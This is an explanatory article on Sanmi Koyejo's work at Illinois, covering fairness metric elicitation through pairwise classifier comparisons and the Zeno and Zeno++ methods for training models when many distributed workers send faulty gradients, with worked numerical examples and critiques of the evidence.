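# Sanmi Koyejo at Illinois: fairness metrics, fault-tolerant distributed learning and DecodingTrust

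## Koyejo's years at Illinois and the people involved

Sanmi Koyejo is a computer scientist who works on trustworthy machine learning. He studies whether programs that learn patterns from examples, instead of following hand-written rules, are fair, robust and private when people deploy them, as well as accurate. Koyejo was on the computer science faculty of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) until 2022 and then moved to Stanford, where he leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) lab.

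At Illinois, Koyejo and colleagues developed metric elicitation, a way of finding out which measure of fairness a person wants by asking them to compare classifiers. They also developed Zeno, a method for training a model across many machines when most of them may be faulty. DecodingTrust, a suite of tests for the trustworthiness of GPT models, appeared in June 2023. Koyejo had left for Stanford by then, but he was a co-author, and Illinois researchers led the project.

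### Dates and posts

Koyejo trained as an electrical engineer, first at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and then at the University of Texas. In an undated interview, The Africa I Know's *Sanmi Koyejo*, he recalled taking his first machine learning courses to build better cognitive radios, which adapt to the signals around them. He then changed fields. He wrote his doctorate under Joydeep Ghosh and spent three years at Stanford as a research associate in psychology. According to the early biography in the University of Illinois' *frontiers big data symposium*, he worked there on machine learning for brain images, mainly with Russell Poldrack and Pradeep Ravikumar. He continued to work on brain imaging throughout his years at Illinois.

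The least certain date is when Koyejo started at Illinois. His doctoral research group in Texas announced the job in July 2015, in WNCG's *Alum Sanmi Koyejo Accepts Faculty Position* (2015), and expected him to begin in fall 2016. In September 2016, *CS @ ILLINOIS Welcomes Ten New Faculty* (Schmitt, 2016) did not list him among the new hires. That may mean little, because several of the ten were not due to arrive until 2017. The department therefore seems to have announced people when it hired them, and it had hired Koyejo the year before. Fall 2016 is still the most likely date, but the 2015 announcement is the only direct support for it.

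Koyejo was probably promoted to associate professor for the 2021–22 academic year, though this date is also inferred from indirect evidence. He was still an assistant professor on 7 June 2021, when Illinois CS published *Koyejo Honored with 2021 Skip Ellis Early Career Award* (2021). Stanford Medicine's later biography, *Sanmi Koyejo*, says he was an associate professor at Illinois before he moved to Stanford. The University of Illinois Board of Trustees' *Promotions in Academic Rank and Change in Tenure, 2022-2023* (2022) lists three members of the computer science department who became associate professors with tenure at the start of the 2022–23 academic year, and Koyejo is not among them. The 2021–22 list would be needed to confirm the date.

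Koyejo's move to Stanford is better documented. He was teaching at Illinois in spring 2021, when Illinois CS's *CS 598 OOK* (2021) listed him as teaching a course on probabilistic graphical models. By the time of his interview with The Africa I Know, he was at Google, on leave from Illinois, and said he was "moving to Stanford in September 2022". That date fits his papers, which carry an Illinois affiliation in August 2022 and a Stanford one in December. It also fits the group's news page, where he dated a Terman Faculty Fellowship, a Stanford award, to September 2022.

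DecodingTrust came out about nine months after Koyejo changed universities, and it is not a product of his time on the Illinois faculty. He did keep ties to Illinois. The university lists him as an adjunct associate professor in its computing school and an affiliate professor in statistics. Koyejo's *Bio* lists the adjunct title alongside his Stanford assistant professorship. The group also won a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for breast cancer risk scoring that brought together Koyejo at Stanford and researchers at Illinois, Arizona State University and the hospital network OSF HealthCare.

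### The research programme in 2021

Descriptions of Koyejo's research changed during his time at Illinois. The early biography for the symposium describes statistical methods for "big data problems", with large brain-imaging datasets as his main interest. By July 2020, he was describing the lab's aim as "adaptive and robust machine learning" in a speaker's note for a brain-mapping meeting (OHBM's *Sanmi Koyejo*, 2020). In 2021 the term was trustworthy machine learning, which the department explained with a problem from hospitals.

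A model can do well on its training data and badly on the data it is used on. Researchers call the difference between the two a distribution shift. In *Koyejo Wins Prestigious Sloan Research Fellowship*, Koyejo told Schmitt (2021) that "the hospital data you train [your system] on looks a little different" from the data at the hospital that will use it. The two hospitals may have different scanners, patients or record-keeping habits. A model trained at the first may rely on a pattern that does not hold at the second, and this problem would not show up in its score on the first hospital's data.

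Brain imaging raises the same difficulty inside a single study. Neuroscientists want to know how regions of the brain interact and how those interactions give rise to behaviour. Scans are expensive, each one holds an enormous number of measurements, and most datasets cover few people, so researchers have reason to pool scans from several centres. But the centres use different machines, so some of the variation in the pooled data comes from the equipment. Koyejo's group built statistical models meant to draw sound conclusions from such mixed data. The group also established some properties of the brain's changing network of connections, which may point to a link between those changes and how well people perform on cognitive tasks.

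Hospitals often cannot pool any of their data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Koyejo worked on models to diagnose the disease and predict its severity from X-rays, but hospitals were reluctant to share images because of privacy and intellectual property concerns. His group turned to federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them and sends back the improved model. Koyejo was developing this with a group of hospitals that included OSF HealthCare, supported by two grants for COVID-19 research. Keeping the records on site does not fully guarantee privacy, because the changes a hospital sends can leak details of its data. The server also depends on what the hospitals send, which is similar to the problem behind Zeno, though the participants in Zeno are computers sharing one training job.

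The department's articles announce awards and describe aims more than results. Schmitt gives no figure for how far a model's accuracy drops at a second hospital, or how much of the loss Koyejo's methods recover. The articles also cover the fairness and fault-tolerance work less than medicine. AIhub's *Sanmi Koyejo and Finale Doshi-Velez win Computing Research Association awards* (2021), from the same month as the Skip Ellis award, summarizes those strands better. It puts distributed and robust learning first, together with metric elicitation, "primarily applied to ML fairness".

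Koyejo connects these subjects through measurement. He told The Africa I Know that he was interested in "the quantities we choose to focus on" and in how that choice affects the way researchers pose and solve a problem. He also said that human expertise is among the best sources of knowledge for making AI trustworthy, so the lab builds tools for learning from people efficiently. This description fits metric elicitation very well, but it fits the fault-tolerance work less well because no human judgement is involved there. That work still depends on what is measured, since the server needs some test of whether a machine's contribution is any good.

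Koyejo won several awards in 2021. A Sloan Research Fellowship, one of 128 that year, provided $75,000 over two years for work on the fairness, robustness and privacy of algorithms in healthcare and neuroimaging. An NSF CAREER award provided $625,000 over five years for statistical models of how brain connectivity changes over time. Seidlitz (2021) reported in *Koyejo's NSF CAREER Award to Shape Probabilistic Models for Neuroscience* that the project aimed to make such models more flexible, faster to compute and less exposed to biases in the data, partly by training across sites that do not share their records. Koyejo also won the Skip Ellis Early Career Award from the Computing Research Association's committee on widening participation, which recognises researchers from underrepresented groups for their research and their service to the profession, especially outreach.

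### The Illinois collaborators

Koyejo wrote the Illinois papers with two nearly separate sets of people. He worked on distributed training with the doctoral student Cong Xie and Indranil Gupta, a specialist in distributed systems, the study of how to make multiple computers work reliably as one. He worked on metrics with the doctoral student Gaurush Hiranandani and co-authors including Shant Boodaghians and Ruta Mehta. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lists both Xie and Hiranandani among its PhD alumni.

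Bo Li links the Illinois years to DecodingTrust. Li was an assistant professor in Koyejo's department and worked on machine learning security, the study of how attackers can fool or corrupt a model and how to stop them, according to Applied Machine Learning Days' *Bo Li*. In October 2022, a month after Koyejo's planned move, Li was still at Illinois and was due to speak in Chicago on the robustness, fairness and privacy of federated learning, according to UChicago CS's *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2022). Li's interests overlapped a good deal with those of Koyejo, whose Sloan fellowship was to support work on the same three properties.

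The "Xie" in "Xie and colleagues" can be either Cong Xie, who worked with Koyejo and Gupta on Zeno, or Chulin Xie, who worked on DecodingTrust.

### Classifiers, error rates and group fairness

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, often just two. It might use a chest X-ray to predict, yes or no, whether a patient will become severely ill. A false positive is a yes for a patient who stays well, and a false negative is a no for a patient who becomes severely ill. The false positive rate is the share of patients who stay well that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of patients who become severely ill that it misses. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the total number of mistakes alone.

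Take an invented hospital with two groups of 100 patients. In each group 20 people will become severely ill and 80 will not.

| | Severely ill: flagged | Severely ill: missed | Stay well: flagged | Stay well: cleared | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 | 20% | 10% | 88% |
| Group B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 78 | 50% | 2.5% | 88% |

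The classifier misses half of the severe cases in group B and a fifth of those in group A, although it makes 12 mistakes in each group. Checking only its accuracy would not reveal this difference. Group fairness requires chosen rates, such as these error rates, to be close across groups. A hospital could choose to require similar false negative rates, similar false positive rates, or both.

A gap of this kind shows that the model serves one group worse, but not why. Koyejo's group had analysed chest X-rays and found racial or ethnic disparities among COVID-19 patients. When The Africa I Know asked him about that work, he said that in healthcare it is hard to tell signals of physiological differences from signals of bias in people, data or models.

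Most classifiers compute a probability and flag every case above some threshold, so one way to close the gap is to move that threshold. Suppose the hospital lowers it for group B until the model catches 16 of the 20 severe cases, which raises false alarms from 2 to 14. Both groups now have a false negative rate of 20%. But group B's false positive rate has risen from 2.5% to 17.5%, well above group A's 10%, and accuracy in group B has fallen to 82%. Some people would also object to using different thresholds for different groups at all.

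Whether this is an improvement depends on the metric, the number used to score a classifier. Koyejo has a series of results showing that thresholds can optimise almost any classification metric, and these later made some of the group's early elicitation methods more efficient. But someone has to supply the metric first. A doctor who counts all errors equally would reject the change for group B, because errors rise from 12 to 18. A doctor who thinks a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm would accept it, because the weighted total falls from 102 to 54.

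## Learning which fairness metric people want

A hospital can choose among many fairness metrics, but it may be unable to satisfy two of them at once. For example, in each of two groups of 100 patients, a classifier might miss 20% of the people who become severely ill and raise a false alarm for 10% of those who stay well. If 20 people become severely ill in the first group and 40 in the second, the classifier flags 24 people in the first group and is right about 16 of them (67%). In the second group, it flags 38 and is right about 32 (84%). This would satisfy someone who defines fairness as equal error rates, but not someone who thinks a flag should be equally reliable for everyone. Retuning the classifier can't satisfy both people as long as severe illness is more common in one group and the classifier catches some cases and raises some false alarms.

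Contradictions like this are common, and there are few formal principles for choosing between the metrics, as Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo observed in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020). To address this, they extended metric elicitation to fairness.

### Finding hidden weights by comparison

The method began with a simpler problem that involved no groups. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019; first preprint 2018) assumes that a doctor has some private sense of how bad each kind of error is but cannot state it as a number. People are often inaccurate when they give absolute scores, so the researchers only asked them to compare pairs of classifiers.

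Their method relies on a link between weights and thresholds. A doctor who thinks a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm should want the classifier to flag anyone whose probability of severe illness is at least 1 in 11, because at that probability flagging and not flagging have equal expected harm, whereas a doctor who counts all errors equally should want a threshold of one half. Each ratio of weights has its own best threshold, so finding the doctor's preferred threshold also reveals the weights.

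A binary search finds the doctor's favourite setting of the weights. The researchers take five evenly spaced settings, work out the best classifier for each, and ask the doctor to compare neighbours, which takes four questions. The doctor likes the classifiers more as the setting nears the favourite and less beyond it, so the answers show which half of the range contains the favourite. The search then repeats inside that half. Ten rounds, or 40 questions, narrow the range about a thousandfold. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate. They also proved that the result stays close to the true favourite if the doctor makes mistakes only when two classifiers are nearly tied.

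The search uses only classifiers that someone could build from the data. Otherwise, a doctor offered a classifier with no errors would choose it, and the researchers would learn nothing about the trade-off.

### Adding fairness to the metric

For the fairness version, Hiranandani and colleagues assumed that the oracle scores classifiers with this formula:

Ψ = (1 − λ)⟨a, r⟩ + λ Σ⟨b, d⟩

- r is the list of the classifier's error rates over all groups together. With two classes it holds the false positive rate and the false negative rate. With k classes it has q = k² − k entries, one for each way of mistaking one class for another.
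- a is a list of weights that give the cost of each kind of error. None is negative, and their squares add up to 1.
- d is the list of gaps between two groups: for each kind of error, the absolute difference between their rates. Every pair of groups has its own d.
- b is the list of weights on those gaps. Every pair of groups has its own b, and the lengths of all these lists add up to 1.
- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much gaps between groups matter compared with errors.

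The angle brackets mean "multiply the matching entries and add the results", and Σ sums over the pairs of groups. Ψ is a cost, so the oracle prefers the classifier with the lower value. The paper's notation is inconsistent here, because the text describes both parts of Ψ as costs but the definition of a question treats the classifier with the larger Ψ as the preferred one.

An invented example with two groups of equal size and a = b = (0.6, 0.8) shows what λ does. Each pair of rates lists the false positive rate first, then the false negative rate.

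| Classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall r | Gap d | ⟨a, r⟩ | ⟨b, d⟩ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.10, 0.20) | (0.20, 0.40) | (0.15, 0.30) | (0.10, 0.20) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 − 0.11λ |
| B | (0.20, 0.35) | (0.20, 0.35) | (0.20, 0.35) | (0, 0) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 − 0.40λ |

The two costs are equal when λ is 0.07/0.29, or about 0.24. A costs less below that value, and B costs less above it. B closes the gap mostly by treating group 1 worse. Group 1's false positive rate doubles and its false negative rate rises by 15 points, while group 2's false negative rate falls by only 5 points. An oracle with λ = 0.5 would still choose B.

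The binary search needs a metric that is linear in the rates. Ψ is not linear, because its absolute values create a kink wherever two groups have equal rates. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore proceed in three stages, choosing questions for which the kinks do not matter.

They first find the weights a by giving all groups the same rates. Every gap is then zero, and Ψ reduces to (1 − λ)⟨a, r⟩. The factor 1 − λ does not change which classifier has the lower Ψ, so the ordinary search recovers a. In the example, an oracle offered rates of (0.40, 0.50) or (0.50, 0.40) for every group would choose the second, because missed cases carry more weight than false alarms.

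To find b, the researchers give group 2 a classifier that flags everyone, with a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0. Group 1's false positive rate cannot be higher than group 2's, and its false negative rate cannot be lower, so the direction of each gap never changes and Ψ becomes linear in group 1's rates. Suppose the true λ is 0.2. Raising group 1's false positive rate adds errors with a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, but it also narrows a gap, which subtracts 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and leaves a net weight of 0.12. Raising its false negative rate adds errors and widens a gap, for a weight of 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.48. The search finds the ratio between the two net weights, 1 to 4. A second search, with a classifier that flags nobody in group 2, finds a ratio of 9 to 4. Since a is already known, these two ratios are enough to solve for b. With more than two groups, the researchers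 split the groups into two sets in many ways, run both searches for each split, and solve the resulting equations together.

Only λ is then left to find. The researchers give every group except the first the error rates of random guessing, and give the first group rates at least as high for every kind of error. This again fixes the direction of every gap. For any guess at λ, they can calculate which rates for group 1 would be best if the guess were right. They then use binary search to find the true value, asking the oracle to compare the rates that different guesses produce. This stage fails if a and b are identical in a case like the example above, because every guess then produces the same rates. The paper's guarantee excludes that case, although a direct choice between A and B would still show whether λ is above or below 0.24.

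These questions simplify the algebra, but a person would find them strange. A doctor, for example, would have to judge a hospital whose software flags every patient in one group. Even the less extreme questions involve poor classifiers, because the search stays close to the rates of random guessing, which every group can reach. In the paper's simulations with two classes, the group whose rates the search varied had error rates between 30% and 70%. The method assumes that a doctor would make the same trade-offs among good classifiers as among these poor ones.

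### Simulated oracles and the number of questions

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated oracles. They generated 100 random metrics for each combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, and recovered weights close to the true ones throughout. The error in a grew only with the number of classes, while the error in b also grew with the number of groups. The error in λ grew only with the number of groups, possibly because errors from the earlier stages cancelled out.

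They then tested whether the recovered metric would rank real classifiers correctly. They trained 100 classifiers on each of four datasets, which covered credit default, income, crime and wine. They defined groups by gender or race, or by colour for the wine. For each of 100 random metrics, they compared the true ranking of the classifiers with the ranking from the recovered metric and with rankings from common defaults, such as equal weights. The recovered metric ranked the classifiers almost perfectly, and the defaults did worse.

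These results show that the mathematics works when the oracle has a metric of the assumed form. They are weaker evidence of how much anyone would gain from using it. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that several defaults did nearly as well on a score that emphasises the top of the ranking, the part that matters most to someone who only wants to pick the best classifier. The reviewer also doubted that randomly generated metrics resemble people's actual metrics.

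The number of questions is a more practical obstacle. According to the paper's formulas, each run of the linear search takes 16(q − 1) log₂(π/2ε) questions, where ε is the tolerance. The procedure needs one run for a and two for each pair of groups, and the search for λ adds 4 log₂(1/ε) questions. At the paper's tolerance of 0.001, two classes and two groups require about 550 questions, which would take an hour and a half at ten seconds a question. Five classes and five groups require about 68,000 questions, or about 190 hours at the same pace.

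If the same weights apply to every pair of groups, one split of the groups is enough, and the large case falls to about 9,700 questions. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) also suggests reducing the burden by giving similar classes the same weights, or by letting a whole population answer through A/B tests. In these tests, a company gives two versions of a product to different users and sees which version they respond to better. Internet companies run thousands of them a day, so the number of questions might be manageable for them. But the tests would use the classifiers on real people, and some of the classifiers do no better than guessing for an entire group, which might be tolerable for film recommendations but not for a hospital.

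### A study with ten people

Evidence from people comes from one study of ten subjects. Hiranandani and colleagues previewed it in an appendix to the quadratic paper, and *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reported it in full. Both accounts give the same results, so they should not count as separate evidence.

The subjects were 25 to 28 years old. Half had no knowledge of machine learning, and only two reported some knowledge of healthcare. On a website, they compared pairs of breast cancer diagnosis classifiers that the researchers had built from a dataset of 699 samples. Flow charts and bar charts showed how many patients out of 100 each classifier would diagnose correctly or incorrectly. The website ran the original binary search with a tolerance of 0.05, which takes five rounds, or 20 questions. It then asked 15 more questions about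 random pairs, without telling the subjects that this part was a test.

The recovered weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each subject's answers to the test questions, and 91% on average. For nine of the ten subjects, the figure was at least 87%. Ali and colleagues noted that they had no baseline for comparison. Many random pairs may have been so far apart that even roughly correct weights would have predicted the answer.

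The subjects' weights differed widely. One subject's made a missed cancer about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and two others' made it about 31 times as bad. The higher figure is imprecise, since a tolerance of 0.05 allows anything from about 20 to 63, but even 20 is far above 1.8. Any hospital that used the method would have to decide whose weights to adopt.

In interviews afterwards, every subject said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing classifiers was easier than giving a number, which is the best support so far for asking people to compare. They also asked for error rates alongside the patient counts, and after a few rounds they tended to look only at the flow charts.

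The study had two classes and no groups, so it tested the 2019 method, not the fairness version. The subjects answered 20 questions to find a single number. Even the smallest fairness problem takes more than 25 times as many questions at the paper's tolerance, and each question shows error rates for each group. No one yet knows whether people can answer those questions consistently. One reviewer had already been disappointed that the fairness paper contained no study with real users, even a preliminary one.

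### What error rates leave out

Two classifiers with the same rates get the same Ψ, even if they differ in other ways. Another NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a hiring program that accepts qualified people from two groups at the same rate, but accepts those from one group only if they live near the job and those from the other only if they live far away. An expert could notice this by examining the program, but not from the rates alone. The reviewer also asked whether it is acceptable in medicine to serve one group worse than necessary to equalise the rates, which is how classifier B closes most of its gap.

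Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledged that their method has the usual limits of group fairness. It can ignore individual fairness, the idea that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. It assumes that groups do not overlap, so it can consider gender and race together only by treating every combination as a separate group, which quickly increases the number of questions. It also needs to know the groups in advance, and has problems if they change or if the records of group membership are wrong. The researchers left these problems to later work. This is a serious gap because the method takes the choice of groups as given, and deciding which groups matter may be one of the most useful things an expert can contribute.

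The formula also cannot represent the preference of someone who wants flags to be equally reliable in every group, which is one side of the conflict that opened this section. The share of flags that are correct is a ratio, and Ψ only adds up weighted error rates and gaps. The method can therefore be used to learn which errors a person wants to equalise and how strongly, but not whether they prefer equal error rates or equally reliable flags. Hiranandani and colleagues planned to extend it to metrics that involve ratios.

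NeurIPS accepted *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) with reservations. The meta-reviewer called it a "borderline submission" that was technically strong but very hard to follow, and asked for a fuller discussion of what the method can't learn because of its assumptions.

### Squared gaps and later work

The quadratic version relaxes one of those assumptions. Under Ψ, a gap of 20 points counts twice as much as a gap of 10. A person might think it is four times as bad, and squaring the gaps allows for that. Because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance, Hiranandani and colleagues run the linear search in several small regions, measure the slope of the metric in each, and reconstruct the curve from the slopes. At a tolerance of 0.01, this took an average of 332 questions for two classes and two groups, and about 19,000 for five of each.

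In the same paper, the researchers simulated oracles with squared gaps and ranked classifiers on the income and credit default datasets. They compared each method's ranking with the oracles' own using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The quadratic method scored above 0.99 on both datasets. The older, simpler method, which assumes the wrong formula for these oracles, still scored about 0.96, while a default that weighted all errors and gaps equally scored 0.38 and 0.50. A slightly wrong formula therefore may not matter much for ranking classifiers, as long as the weights are learned from the person whose preferences the metric should reflect.

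Hiranandani and colleagues listed the question of who should be asked among the limits of their work, and warned that a wrongly elicited fairness metric could make things worse for the groups it should protect. In *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, a doctoral thesis that Koyejo supervised, Hiranandani (2021) suggested asking groups of ethicists or other relevant decision-makers. Hiranandani also found a use for elicitation that needs no human judge. If a program can score a classifier but its scoring formula is hidden, the same approach can estimate how the score responds to small changes, and a developer can use that estimate to train a classifier that scores better.

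*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends metric elicitation beyond error rates to include costs and rewards such as a model's price or speed, and tests the extended method on synthetic data. At Stanford, Koyejo has taught a course on machine learning from human preferences and worked on a book about the subject.

Research on preferences often uses the standard Bradley-Terry-Luce model of choice, in which every answer is partly random and mistakes become more likely as the two options get closer. The guarantees for metric elicitation instead assume that the oracle makes mistakes only on near-ties. A doctor who misreads a chart early on breaks that assumption, and the binary search may then permanently discard the half of the range that contains the right weights.

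## Training when most machines may be faulty

A single faulty machine can derail the training of a model. Zeno, a method Koyejo developed with Cong Xie and Indranil Gupta, guards against faulty machines as long as the coordinating machine has reliable data of its own.

### A server and its workers

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce its loss, which measures how bad those predictions are. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random sample of data, takes a step, and repeats this many times.

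In each round of distributed SGD, a server sends the current parameters, x, to m workers. Each worker draws its own sample, computes a gradient and sends it back. The server combines the m gradients using an aggregation rule, usually a plain average, and subtracts γ times the result from x, where γ is the step size. Averaging cancels much of the noise from small samples.

Averaging offers no protection against a bad worker, though. Suppose 19 workers send a gradient of 1 and the twentieth sends −1,000. The average is −49.05, and the model takes a huge step in the wrong direction. An attacker could cause this, but so could a flipped bit in memory or a software bug. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) uses the term "Byzantine" for all such workers, whether they have broken down or an attacker controls them.

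Researchers usually plan for the worst case, in which faulty workers can send anything, see what the honest workers have computed, and collude. The Illinois papers also allow a different set of workers to be faulty in every round, so the server can't just identify the faulty workers and exclude them.

### Rules that need an honest majority

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle of the values the workers sent. In the example above it gives 1, the right answer. Krum, a rule from 2017, selects one worker's whole gradient. For each gradient, the server adds up the squared distances to its m − q − 2 nearest neighbours, where q is the number of faulty workers, and uses the gradient with the smallest total. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta also proposed the Phocas rule in 2018. Like the median, it comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few extreme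 values can't distort.

The median and Krum both need honest workers to outnumber faulty ones. If 11 of 20 workers are faulty and send −1 while the rest send 1, the median is −1. Krum would also choose −1, because the 11 faulty gradients are identical and so have no distance between them. Krum formally requires slightly more than an honest majority, and allows at most eight faulty workers out of 20.

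Even an honest majority may not be enough. Earlier proofs showed that the combined gradient stays within some distance of the true one. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) accepted those proofs but pointed out that a nearby gradient can still point the wrong way. If the true gradient is 0.1 and a rule guarantees a result within 0.3 of it, then −0.2 satisfies the guarantee, but following it increases the loss. The danger grows as training succeeds, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in the workers' samples remains. They proved that the median and Krum can both fail in this way under certain conditions, and confirmed it in experiments. They argued that a robust rule should instead guarantee that the combined gradient does not, on average, point against the true one.

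### How Zeno scores a gradient

Zeno does not look for agreement among the workers. The server tests whether each gradient would actually reduce the loss. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, defined the score of a gradient u as:

f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here f is the loss on a small sample of the server's own data. The first two terms measure how far the loss would fall if the server took a step using u alone. The last term penalizes large gradients, where ρ is a small constant and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The server draws a new sample each round, after the gradients arrive, so a faulty worker cannot tailor its gradient to the sample.

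Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and the loss f = x²/2, with x = 1, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005. The true gradient is 1 and the current loss is 0.5.

| Gradient u | x after the step | Loss after the step | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0.0005 | 0.0945 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0.605 | −0.105 | 0.0005 | −0.1055 |
| −10 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.05 | −1.55 |

A gradient of 10 would also be wrong, but it would score 0.45, more than the correct one, because the step happens to land exactly on the minimum. A high score means that a gradient is useful at this point, but not necessarily that the worker is honest.

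The server then ranks the gradients, drops the b lowest and averages the other m − b. It has to choose b in advance, and b must be at least q. It will usually drop some honest gradients.

### Testing the claim about one honest worker

Xie and colleagues wrote that "we need assume only one non-faulty worker". Adding faulty gradients to a ranking can only push the honest ones down, so the score at each rank is at least as high as the score at the same rank among the honest gradients alone. If b is at least q, every gradient that the server keeps therefore scores at least as high as an honest counterpart. With 19 faulty workers out of 20, the server would set b = 19 and keep only the top gradient, which scores at least as high on the sample as the one honest gradient.

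The convergence theorem turns this into a bound on the size of the true gradient, which should approach zero as the model approaches a point where small steps no longer help. For a suitably smooth loss, and a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most:

C/√T + 2V × (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)²

C does not depend on T, and V is a limit on the variance of an honest gradient. More steps reduce the first term but have no effect on the second. With 20 workers, the fraction in the second term takes these values:

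| Faulty workers, q | Dropped gradients, b | (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 19 | 19 | 1 |
| 0 | 19 | 400 |

Overestimating the number of faulty workers weakens the bound. With 12 faulty workers, dropping 16 gradients, the number the researchers used in their experiments, makes the term 20 times as large as dropping 12. If the server prepares for 19 faulty workers and there are none, the bound is too weak to be of much use.

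The bound is probably pessimistic, however. When b = 0, Zeno is the plain average, and the standard analysis of SGD without faults has no such lasting error. Xie and colleagues also tried values of b from 8 to 18 with eight faulty workers and found Zeno robust to the choice, although the fraction in the bound grows about 400-fold over that range.

The proof also contains a mistake. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Trial and Trust* that it treats the server's sample as independent of the server's step, even though the server uses that sample to choose the step. Gradients that score best on a small sample do so partly by chance, so the loss tends to look better on the sample than on all the data. The objection seems right, and it also undermines the Zeno paper's remark that a single data point is theoretically enough for scoring. In analyzing their own, similar method,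 Molodtsov and colleagues included an extra error term that shrinks as the server's sample grows.

So one honest worker is enough only if the server is also honest, holds data representative of the whole training set, and sets b high enough. The data requirement is easy to meet when a company splits its own dataset among its machines, but much harder in federated learning, where hospitals or phone users don't share their records. Xie and colleagues extended the theorem to workers with different data, but the server still had access to all of it. They were thinking of volunteer computing, where a coordinator sends pieces of a dataset to people who lend their computers.

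### What the experiments found

The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They used 20 workers, made 8 or 12 of them faulty, and averaged ten repeats of each experiment. Each worker computed gradients from 100 images at a time, and the server scored those gradients using only four. The server dropped 9 gradients when 8 workers were faulty and 16 gradients when 12 were faulty.

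In one set of tests, faulty workers trained on flipped labels, with class 0 swapped for class 9, class 1 for class 8, and so on. With 8 faulty workers, Zeno did about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better than the plain average, the median or Krum. In the other set, faulty workers all sent the same gradient with its sign reversed. With 12 of them, only Zeno avoided a complete breakdown in training. Zeno learned more slowly than fault-free training in both sets, but with no faults it was as fast as the plain average.

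Surprisingly, the plain average did well against 8 workers with flipped signs. Xie and colleagues explained that neither kind of fault changes the length of a gradient, so the honest majority can cancel out the faulty minority. With 12 honest workers and 8 reversed ones, the average is about (12 − 8)/20, or one fifth, of the true gradient, so training takes short steps in the right direction. With 12 reversed workers, it is about minus one fifth, and training increases the loss. If the 8 faulty workers had sent much larger gradients, the plain average would have failed against them too.

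Zeno worked with 12 faulty workers, but the median and Krum have no guarantee in that case, so those results are not a fair comparison of the rules. The results with 8 faulty workers are a better comparison, and Zeno's advantage there was smaller. The faults were also fairly simple, and none was designed specifically to defeat Zeno.

When the workers held different parts of the data, correct gradients varied more and were harder to tell from faulty ones. Zeno still made reasonable progress with flipped labels, and Krum did especially badly. Scoring required modest computation. The researchers estimated that the server did less work per round than a single worker, and less than it would have done with Krum, though more than with the median.

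### Zeno++ and training without rounds

Waiting for every worker makes each round as slow as the slowest worker. In asynchronous training, the server updates the model as soon as any gradient arrives, so it has no set of gradients to rank. Faulty workers can also send many gradients in a row or impersonate another worker.

For this setting, *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) replaced the ranking with a threshold. The server computes a gradient v from its own validation data and rescales each incoming gradient g to the length of v. It accepts g if γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² is at least −γε, where ⟨v, g⟩ is large when the two gradients point the same way and ε sets how lenient the test is. This approximates the original score without recalculating the loss for every gradient. The server no longer needs an estimate of the number of faulty workers, but someone has to choose ε.

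In the one-parameter example, v is 1. The server scales an incoming gradient of −10 down to −1 and scores it −0.102, using the paper's settings of γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.002. This is below the pass mark of −0.01, so the server rejects the gradient. It scales a gradient of 10 down to 1 and accepts it, which does no harm.

The tests again used CIFAR-10, with ten workers, of which 4 or 8 sent reversed and enlarged gradients. With 4 faulty workers, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than asynchronous training without any attack. With 8, it was slower still but made reasonable progress. It wrongly rejected about half of the correct gradients, while Kardam, the only earlier method for this setting, rejected nearly 99% of them.

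To test whether the server needed the unreliable workers at all, Xie and colleagues trained a model only on the 2,500 images they had set aside for the server. It did much worse than the model trained with Zeno++, so a dataset too small for training can still be good enough for checking workers' updates.

### Later defences

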